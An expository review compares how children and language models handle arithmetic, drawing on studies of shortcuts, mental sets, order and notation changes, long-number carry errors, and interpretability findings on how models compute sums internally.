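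Benny could explain his rules and kept to them under questioning, so his errors weren't slips. Erlwanger visited him twice a week for eight weeks and tried to correct the rules. Five weeks later, Benny converted 29/10 to 2.9, but he still gave .3 + .4 as .07. He also gave 3/10 + 4/10 as .7 and thought both answers were right, because one question contained decimals and the other didn't. A person can evidently hold incompatible answers to two forms of the same question, much as language models sometimes give contradictory answers about a concept.

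Benny was only one pupil, but his kind of mistake with decimals was not unusual. The National Academies in the United States cite a survey in which 68% of sixth-graders said that 4 + .3 is .7.

### Shortcuts that people leave unused

Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern studied whether children would find a shortcut on their own for problems such as 17 + 26 − 26, where the last two numbers cancel and the answer is the first. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes their 1998 experiment with 39 German second-graders. In the first session, each child solved ten such problems, mixed with ten of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, where nothing cancels. Thirty-one of the children never used the shortcut.

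Those 31 children continued for seven more weekly sessions. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems where the shortcut worked, while the other still received a mix of problems where it did and didn't work. Almost all the children in both groups eventually found the shortcut. But in the session a week after they first used it, many went back to calculating at first. Fewer than 35% used the shortcut on any of the first four problems, although more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session.

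Children who had practised only on problems with the shortcut found it earlier and used it more, including on new problems where it didn't work, such as *a* + *b* + *b*. The number-sense prompt had a similar effect on most of the models in *SenseMath*.

Children who saw both kinds of problem used the shortcut less. *How we use what we learn in Math* draws a stronger conclusion from this, suggesting that young children may not deliberately recognise when the shortcut works and may know only that it suits a certain class of problems. That would be a weakness in judging when the shortcut applies, but the mixed problems may also have reduced its use by keeping the children in the habit of calculating.

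Siegler and Roberto Araya built a computer simulation that reproduced much of the children's behaviour. It started with the ability to add and subtract and the rule that any number minus itself is zero. At first it still calculated every problem, because it processed the leftmost number before the others and started adding before comparing the other two. If children work the same way, they can know everything the shortcut requires and still fail to use it because of where they look first.

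The experiment also shows that people can misreport how they solved a problem. Before they first reported using the shortcut, almost 90% of the children answered some problems within four seconds, too quickly to have added and subtracted, yet said they had calculated. Siegler takes this as evidence that they discovered the shortcut unconsciously, but some may have hidden it because they thought skipping the sum was cheating. Either way, a researcher who relied on the children's reports would have undercounted shortcuts, and someone who relies on a model's written working may make the same mistake.

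Watchorn (2007) found that many children with strong calculation skills didn't use the shortcut on problems such as 17 + 26 − 26, where the two 26s cancel out.

Older pupils often overlook shortcuts for three-digit subtraction. The quick way to find 701 − 698 is to count up from 698, which takes three steps. Christoph Selter called this method "adding up" in 2001 (Csíkos, 2016). He and several others found that pupils rarely use it unless asked. Heinze, Marschick and Lipowsky (2009), in *Addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers*, likewise note that many pupils don't learn to choose methods flexibly during primary school.

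*Children's arithmetic strategy use and strategy change*, a study published in December 2025, followed 1,947 pupils from the end of third grade to the end of fourth. It sorted them into five groups by the methods they used for multi-digit addition and subtraction. One of the three largest groups mostly used written column methods and another mostly calculated mentally, so an average for all pupils would hide large differences in how they calculate.

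Young adults appear to count up more flexibly than children. But researchers tested the two groups differently, so some of the difference may come from the tests.

Practice can also make people overlook a simpler method. Psychologists call this a mental set, and the classic demonstration is Abraham Luchins's water-jug experiments, first published in 1942. Suppose you have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and need to measure out 100. You can fill the largest, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, you get jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure out 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 is 20, but 23 − 3 is quicker. People who have practised the long method tend to keep using it. They can subtract 3 from 23, so habit explains why they don't use the shortcut.

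This evidence weakens the case that failing to use a shortcut shows a deficit peculiar to machines. A model that calculates 71 + 28 − 27 from left to right is doing what most of Siegler and Stern's second-graders did at first. The rates aren't comparable, because the psychologists counted children who ever used the shortcut, whereas Zhuang and colleagues counted individual solutions. Matching children is also a low standard for systems that people want to use as tutors.

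However, if pupils can multiply 534.6 by 0.545 correctly with no idea how large the result should be, a correct product is weak evidence of number sense in people as well as language models. Reys and Yang made this point about pupils in 1998, when they argued for looking "beyond correct answers" in reports of computational tests.

### Whether procedures come first

Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali for their comparison with people who become fluent in procedures before they understand the concepts. But the paper argues that procedural and conceptual knowledge build on each other. A pupil who understands that 98 is 100 − 2 can learn the shortcut for 98 × 14 more easily. Using the shortcut on 97 and 96 may then help the pupil see why the correction grows, which makes it easier to adapt the method to 198.

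Rittle-Johnson (2006) cites the 2001 study as evidence that teaching a procedure directly can improve conceptual knowledge. This is compatible with procedures coming first in a particular lesson, but it doesn't establish a general order. It also makes procedural and conceptual knowledge look more closely connected than Zhuang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

Research on problems such as 17 + 26 − 26 is also evidence against a fixed order between learning to calculate and understanding the principles involved. Siegler reports that even preschoolers have some grasp of the principle that adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing, and that under favourable conditions they use it to skip the calculation. Watchorn found that some children seemed to start using this shortcut before they had much experience of addition and subtraction, while others kept calculating even after they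 had become very good at it.

The human evidence supports the claim that a person can be fluent in a procedure without understanding it, which is narrower than the claim in *SenseMath*. It doesn't show that fluency without understanding is the normal first stage, or that understanding will follow in a model because it sometimes does in a child. Zhuang and colleagues tested each model at only one point in its development, so their main results can't show which ability developed first.

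### People and models on the same questions

Direct comparisons are scarce, and the best of them uses riddles. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, there are 10 peaches, 7 are taken away, and you now have 7, because you have the ones that were taken. In the altered version, you have 10 peaches, 3 are taken away, and you now have 7, which is ordinary subtraction. A good solver should look for a trick only in the first.

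The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people. The models averaged 68% correct and the people 66%, but they did well on opposite kinds of question:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on genuine riddles | 85% | 51% |
| Correct on altered riddles | 51% | 81% |
| Looked for a trick in genuine riddles | 83% | 63% |
| Looked for a trick in altered riddles | 50% | 12% |

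The last two rows are the most relevant to applicability judgment. They differ by 52 points for people and 33 for models, so people were better at telling when a question called for a trick. The models had some of this ability, unlike the *SenseMath* models that answered yes to nearly every problem. Looking for a trick caused 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles.

Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

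People had one advantage in that they could think for as long as they liked, while the models had extended reasoning turned off and were asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. There was also a large difference between models that the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually recognised when there was no trick. Since models have read far more riddles than most people have, the results may not apply to arithmetic problems like 98 × 14. But they show that people and models can be almost equally accurate and fail for opposite reasons.

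In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on arithmetic problems from Marci DeCaro's earlier research on people. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, a solver can ignore the 7 on each side and add 5 and 9. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add all three numbers and subtract 3. They gave the models six problems of each kind and varied which kind came first.

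When prompted to reason step by step, all three models averaged three steps on the short problems, whether they saw the short or the long problems first. If they had formed a mental set, they should have used more steps after seeing the long problems first. Haq and colleagues still attribute the extra steps to a mental set created by the prompt, because models sometimes took only one step without the prompt. But the models may only have been following the instruction to reason step by step.

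A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is that three of the twelve answers printed in the paper are wrong, two for the short problems and one for the long ones. For example, it gives 15 as the missing number in 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, where the answer is 19. If the researchers marked the models against these answers, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored four out of six on the short problems and five out of six on the long ones, which are the highest scores the paper reports. The wrong answers alone could therefore explain the finding that two of the models did better on the long problems.

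Haq and colleagues say that people typically solve the short problems in one step, but they tested no people. Zhuang and colleagues report no human scores on the *SenseMath* questions either, although they define number sense by what people do.

Ying Cheng, who worked on *SenseMath*, had already helped develop a test of number sense for people. Cheng, Patrick Kirkland and Nicole McNeil published a validity argument for a brief assessment of "mature number sense" in 2024. Zhuang and colleagues cite it to support looking at more than accuracy on isolated tasks. Giving that assessment to models, and the *SenseMath* questions to adults, would allow a much more direct comparison of people and models.

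Testing adults would also help check the disputed answer key. If most adults said yes to control items such as 47 × 40, it would be hard to count a model's yes as a failure of number sense. If most said no, the models' answers would look much more like a real difference from people.

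## Whether correct addition survives changes of order, notation and length

Addition can test understanding without depending on shortcuts or on which methods people prefer. Yan and colleagues argue that a model that understands the rule should add just as accurately when the numbers are swapped or written in unfamiliar symbols, and should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer.

Changes of order, notation and length each make addition harder for reasons that have little to do with the rule for adding. Changing 1,365 + 7 to 7 + 1,365 makes the columns harder to line up because the shorter number comes first. Unfamiliar symbols require a lookup in every column. Longer numbers give the solver more chances to make a mistake. A solver who gets 99% of columns right will get about 97% of three-digit sums right, but only about 82% of twenty-digit sums.

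To test all three changes, Yan and colleagues compiled 100,000 additions of whole numbers below 2⁶⁴, a twenty-digit number. These form 50,000 pairs, each with the same two numbers added in both orders. The ordinary prompt told models to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. Most open models answered every question ten times, while some commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered a tenth of the set once. In the abstract, Yan and colleagues give accuracies of 73.8% to 99.8% for 12 leading models on ordinary digits. Their full results also include weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B with 43%.

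### Swapping the two numbers

Yan and colleagues report that models violated the law A + B = B + A in up to 20% of pairs, meaning that a model got one order right and the other wrong. Slips alone could produce a rate like this. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, whatever the order, and slips independently each time. It gets the first order right and the second wrong with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the two orders differ in correctness in

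2*a*(1 − *a*)

of pairs. At 90% accuracy this is 18%, even though the order makes no difference to the model at all. At 99% accuracy it is still 2%.

If some sums are easier than others, slips produce fewer disagreements, so the formula gives an upper limit. Yan and colleagues tested three small models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next token. Given these models' overall accuracy, the limits are 49% for Llama-3.1-8B, 44% for Llama-3-8B and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B. The observed shares were 27%, 24% and 15%, so they need no explanation beyond slips. (The highest of them is above the 20% in the abstract, which is closer to the average of the three.)

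Temperature 0 doesn't remove slips, because a model that gives a wrong digit only slightly more probability than the right one will write it nearly every time. Repeated answers with some randomness are more informative, because a real effect of order should persist across runs and a slip should not. If a model had the same chance *a* of success in both orders, the probability that one order would come out right and the other wrong in all ten runs is 2[*a*(1 − *a*)]¹⁰. Even at its largest, when *a* is one half, this gives an expected count of only about 0.1 such pairs in 50,000.

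Yan and colleagues found many more than that in some models:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Pairs that differ in at least 5 of 10 runs | Pairs that differ in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33% | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama-3-70B | 69% | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 5,086 | 1,771 |
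| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 812 | 25 |

Independent slips can't explain the 1,771 pairs for Llama-3.3-70B in which the order of the numbers made a lasting difference. These pairs are good evidence that the model doesn't use the same method for every sum, but they make up only 3.5% of the total, far less than the 20% figure. In Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model in the table, lasting violations affected only 1 pair in 2,000.

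Yan and colleagues note that larger Llama models were sometimes more prone to violations than smaller ones, and take this as a sign that size doesn't bring deeper understanding. But a pair can count in the last column only if the model gets one of its orders right ten times out of ten. Llama-3-8B gets two-thirds of its answers wrong, so it has fewer chances to be consistently right in one order and consistently wrong in the other.

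### Replacing the digits

To test notation, Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 became dcce + dae. The prompt included an addition table for the letters (v + v = du, for example, which is 5 + 5 = 10), instructions for lining up the numbers and carrying, and two worked examples, but no key matching letters to digits. A model could follow these instructions without working out what the letters meant.

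Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 93% to 10% for GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues summarise the result as 7.5% or less, but several models did better, including DeepSeek-V3 at 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, at 56%.

Other reasoning models also tended to lose less accuracy. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and this version got 27% of the letter sums right, compared with 4% for Llama-3.3-70B. For models with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 11% and 0.6%. Extended reasoning only raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 9% to 11%, however. Some reasoning models also did poorly with ordinary digits, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 74%. Yan and colleagues suggest that such models may overthink simple problems.

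The averages combine the effects of new symbols and long numbers. In one follow-up test, Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of sums written in letters right when the numbers had one to three digits, 24% at four to six digits, and less than 1% at eighteen to twenty. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are hard to reconcile with the model's overall score of 0.6% and another table in the paper gives 29% for the shortest numbers. Still, they suggest small models can do some short sums in the new notation but make more errors as the numbers get longer.

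In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used a much easier notation test, with only five sums of three- to five-digit numbers and a key that listed the symbol for every digit. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 100%, although they had scored 10% and 16% in the other study. New symbols alone therefore don't prevent these models from adding correctly. But the key let a model translate the problem into ordinary digits, add as usual, and answer in digits. The results show that the models could decode the symbols and add, but they don't establish whether the models could add directly in an unfamiliar notation.

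De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols that were words and formed a sentence. For example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, with "what" for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. Each percentage below covers 50 answers, ten for each sum:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
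| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that ask for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that ask a one-word question | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always tried to do the sum, so it hadn't mistaken the task. It just got the sum wrong more often when the words meant something. R1 sometimes answered the question in the sentence instead. (Its scores match GPT-4o's exactly in four of the five rows, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table.)

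The sums and the decoding steps were the same in every row, so the words themselves must have interfered. A solver that understood the rule well shouldn't be affected so strongly, although people are also slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. De Leeuw and colleagues didn't test people. They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities, which is hard to reconcile with o1 making only three mistakes, all at the hardest level.

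Yan and colleagues also found that misleading symbols reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar ones. When digits stood for other digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% of the shortest sums right, compared with 55% when letters stood for digits. To add with reassigned digits, a model has to apply a rule and also suppress what it has learned about 0 and 1.

Training in one notation didn't carry over to the other. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, it got 97% of those right and none of the letter sums. After training on letter sums, it got 31% of those right, and its score on ordinary sums fell from 83% to zero. If the model had used a single rule for both notations, practice with one might have helped with the other. But intensive training on one format can make a model use that format everywhere, so the losses don't show that it had no general rule beforehand.

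### Changing the numbers in a word problem

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on eight-digit addition rose from 84% to 95% when Yan and colleagues put the sums into stories. They modelled the stories on a much better-known test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). *GSM-Symbolic* took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, and created 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers.

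Most of the 25 models tested in *GSM-Symbolic* did worse on the new versions of the questions than on the originals. The paper hypothesizes that models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead "replicate reasoning steps from their training data". A model that had seen the original questions in training would have an advantage on them, which could explain the drop.

The new numbers were also larger. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an analysis published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, estimates how often two small models would get all three calculations in that question right. The larger numbers lowered the estimate by 4.5 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, whose actual drop over the whole test was 5.9 points, and by less than 1 point for Llama-3-8B.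 These estimates cover a single question, but they show that a model could set up every problem correctly and still score lower on the new versions.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that allowed questions to differ in difficulty, and found a clear change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20. The new numbers were larger overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of those cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not statistically significant with any of four other prompts, two of which asked for code instead of a written solution. A non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially with only 100 original questions, but these results leave little support for a claim about all language models.

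The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* was that adding an irrelevant clause to each question lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Those questions weren't released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used new ones to test GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy again fell sharply at first, but many of the added clauses were ambiguous, such as a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before. After another model filtered out every clause that a reasonable reader might take into account, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Only 117 of 945 questions remained, so the test could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that the original drop had more to do with interpreting the question than with arithmetic.

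Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) avoided large numbers in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one of their GSM8K questions, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A program calculated each new answer from the structure of the original problem, and automatic checks rejected versions whose wording no longer fitted the numbers.

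On 732 altered GSM8K questions, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS got 88% right, DeepSeek-R1 81% and Google's Gemma 4 74%. Barker and colleagues describe these scores as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%, because they altered only questions that GPT-OSS had originally answered correctly. But 100% is the wrong starting point for the other two models. GPT-OSS got 1,885 of the 2,000 original questions right and Gemma 4 got 1,627, so Gemma 4 must have missed at least 258 of those 1,885 in their original form. That is 14%, or about half of its reported drop if the questions that passed the checks were typical. The same calculation gives 12% for DeepSeek-R1.

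Even for GPT-OSS, some of the drop may be due to chance. The questions were chosen because the model got them right once, and it would get some of them wrong on a second attempt. Barker and colleagues didn't ask the original questions again to measure this. They also acknowledge that some answers may have been cut off or hard for their software to read. Changing the numbers did little damage on two collections of shorter, simply worded problems. Most of those questions passed the checks, and all three models got at least 96% of the altered versions right.

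### Making the numbers longer

Yan and colleagues found that many models became less accurate at four to six digits, recovered at eight to ten, and then declined again. The recovery is hard to explain if the models apply a single rule. The paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B show a steadier decline, from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine. Accuracy then stays almost level up to thirteen digits and falls to 52% at nineteen. It rises to 58% at twenty digits, perhaps because those sums are easier. The twenty-digit numbers are all below 2⁶⁴ and so begin with 1, which means the first column is always 1 + 1.

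In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google tested models on much longer numbers. They gave each model 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all from 2025 and have since been overtaken. Without a tool, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at twenty digits.

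Many of the errors fell into two types. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left calculates 5,555,550 + 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen in about 1 in 50,000 random answers.

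The other type involves borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. In 147 + 255, the tens column comes to 10 once you include the carry from the units. A model that fails to carry into the hundreds writes 302 instead of 402. In 142 + 256, the tens column comes to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 498 instead of 398.

Mistakes with carries and misaligned numbers together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made mistakes with carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers.

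#### How tokens affect alignment

GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter token. The model's accuracy was significantly higher when the length was a multiple of three. Yan and colleagues' test would count such uneven results against the model. The pattern shows that GPT-5's method depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, but it doesn't show that the model has memorised particular sums.

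The size of the shifts also matched the size of the tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. Bie and colleagues found more misalignments overall in models with single-digit tokens, so larger tokens may reduce these errors if they are all the same size.

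All the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted in the same direction, as if the first number were the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first. If so, models may add numbers of different lengths more accurately in one order than the other, which could explain some of the lasting order effects Yan and colleagues found.

#### Why borderline carries are difficult

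A model that writes only the answer has to begin with the leftmost digit. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models look just one column ahead to predict carries. This works for 147 + 293, because the tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are. It fails for 147 + 255, because 4 and 5 make 9 and the carry depends on the units, so the model can't reliably predict whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

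Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this method would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They assume that the nineteen possible totals of two digits, 0 to 18, are equally likely. With random digits, however, 9 is the most common total, at one time in ten, so 95% is a better estimate. Two small models with single-digit tokens, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. Their errors were concentrated where the middle digits added up to 9, as the proposal predicts.

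Bie and colleagues describe the carrying errors of larger models with a simple formula. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine to 10, so about 19% of columns are borderline, and the share is the same if you include carries from the right. A 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. With *p* = 0.01, the model gets 0.99¹⁹ of these sums right, or about 83%, even though it handles 99% of borderline columns correctly:

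| Length of the numbers | Sums right if *p* = 1% | Sums right if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 98% | 91% |
| 50 digits | 91% | 61% |
| 100 digits | 83% | 38% |

These percentages leave out misalignments, which would lower them further. To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns a model got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, and closest for Gemma 3. Several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

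### A missing rule or a rule with slips

Memorization can't explain most of the correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of Yan and colleagues' sums right, but there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so its training text can have contained almost none of those pairs. The errors in longer sums also look like errors in column addition, since most involve lining up the numbers or carrying. This suggests a general method that sometimes goes wrong.

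A general method can still be faulty. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed whenever the digits added up to 9 would also fail in particular columns at a steady rate, without ever having the full rule for carrying. But it would fail very often, because a fifty-digit sum has about five such columns and the chance of guessing them all correctly is only 1 in 32. Any model that does much better must take more than one column into account. Such a model can add by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, because its method works on new numbers, though Yan and colleagues would still want it to work on all of them.

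Asking the same question many times helps distinguish occasional failure from inability, but Bie and colleagues asked each sum only once. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every ordinary addition problem at least once, including the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. One success in 32 attempts is a low standard, but a model is very unlikely to guess a ten-digit answer by luck.

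Liu and colleagues also used base 7, where a column carries at 7 instead of 10, so 5 + 6 is written 14. This changes the notation but keeps the digits familiar, and the prompt explained how to carry. On three-digit additions, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve 93% of the problems, so the low first score fits a model that can do these sums, but very unreliably.

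In base-7 multiplication, by contrast, the same model solved none of the problems with seven or more digits in 32 attempts at each. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 14% of six-digit multiplications at the first attempt and 84% within 32. If each attempt had independently had a 14% chance of success, it would have solved 99% within 32. Some problems were evidently much harder for it than others, so its failures weren't all random slips. The limit on answer length may have contributed to the failures, since long multiplication takes many steps.

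If a model fails only because it lacks the rule, explaining the rule should help. Yan and colleagues added instructions for column addition and worked examples to the prompt, and another model, Phi-4, judged whether the solutions added and carried correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share judged to carry correctly fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt version. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on familiar patterns and can't apply an explicit rule. They say the instructions consistently made models worse, but one version slightly improved Llama-3.2-11B, from 17% to 20%.

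The judge's scores are also doubtful. It accepted the column additions in only 82% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions with ordinary digits, although 99.8% of the answers were right. Perhaps some solutions didn't show each column. Asking models to explain addition in their own words before doing the sum left Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged, at 72%, and raised Llama-3.2-11B to 27%. So the prescribed way of working may have hurt Qwen2.5-7B, rather than having to think about the rule.

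When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it made almost no arithmetic slips. It usually added the numbers with a short program, and its accuracy no longer fell steeply at greater lengths. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

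## How models compute arithmetic internally

The errors that models make in long sums suggest a general method that sometimes goes wrong, but different methods can produce the same answers and even the same errors. Researchers can look for the method more directly, because anyone with a copy of a model can record every number it calculates on the way to an answer. They can then try to determine whether these calculations represent properties of numbers, such as their size or whether they are even, or only patterns that happen to give right answers.

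A typical model has a few dozen layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers (a vector), which every layer updates in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, made of thousands of simple units called neurons, transforms the result. In the prompt "36 + 59 =", the vector at the equals sign determines the answer after the last layer.

### Reading the activity and changing it

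In probing, researchers record a model's internal vectors while it solves many problems, then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some property of each problem from those vectors, such as whether adding the units digits produces a carry. If the probe predicts accurately on new problems, the vectors contain that information in a form a simple program can read.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that got 97% of one- to six-digit additions right. (This is a different Yan from the one who tested addition in swapped order.) Probes could detect the form of the expression, such as *a* + *a* rather than *a* + *b*, in the early and middle layers. Probes for carries improved from layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19. Probes could reliably read the separate digits of the sum after about layer 28, and the right answer became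 the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan concludes that the model computes sums in stages instead of recalling them, though not necessarily by the school method.

The task may have been easier for some of these probes than it seems. Yan tested whether the sum was readable by having probes choose among totals in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509. Each of those totals ends in a different digit, so a probe could pass by reading only the last digit. The evidence for carries is also ambiguous. The sum 36 + 59 ends in 5, which is less than 6, so the units column must have carried. If the vectors contain the two numbers and the last digit of their sum, a probe might work out a carry that the model never used.

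Information that can be decoded from inside a model can be a by-product of its computation, and making that information easier to decode doesn't necessarily improve the model's arithmetic. Barman and colleagues found that models with more decodable digits were no better at adding longer numbers.

Researchers can intervene by changing a model's internal activity and observing how its answer changes. For example, a researcher could save the vector for 36 while a model works on 36 + 59, then substitute it for the vector for 21 while the model works on 21 + 59. If the answer changes from 80 to 95, the model was using that vector to identify the first number. The researcher could then replace only the part of the vector that seems to encode the last digit. If the answer changes to 85, as if the problem were 26 + 59, the model uses that part for the last digit.

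Removing part of a model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes gives stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it tests whether the answer depends on the information the probe found. The test can still mislead, since removing one part of the activity may disrupt others, and the model may reach the same answer by a second route even if it normally uses the part that was removed.

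### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to study addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produced the answer. Most of the model's performance required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of those blocks.

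Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. When the model worked out 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to properties such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and 158 ended up with the highest total even though no single neuron picked it out.

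Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, then silenced the neurons for one type at a time. On problems that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on problems that didn't. Accuracy fell much further when they silenced neurons from several of the rules that fitted a problem. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

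The problems the model got wrong matched more of the rules on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail on problems that too few rules covered. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. Some rules also had exceptions, such as a neuron that responded to most even numbers but missed a few. Errors of this kind look more like a wrong answer narrowly getting the most support than like ignorance of how to subtract.

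This system developed gradually during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons that mattered at the end already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of earlier versions, and there was no sign that the rules had replaced some other method. The small networks that learned modular addition instead memorised answers first and developed a general method later.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They note that people chose the categories for the neurons, so other groupings are possible. The models they studied also process 226 as one token, but column subtraction needs separate digits, so a model with single-digit tokens might work differently.

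### Numbers as positions on dials

Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, look more orderly in Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who also studied Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circular dials. The representation is a combination of *a* itself and, for each dial,

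cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*),

where *T* is the number of positions on the dial: 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the dial with ten positions, 6, 16 and 36 all point the same way, so the dial gives the last digit. Together with the steady increase in size, the circles form a spiral, or helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Positions on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
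|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
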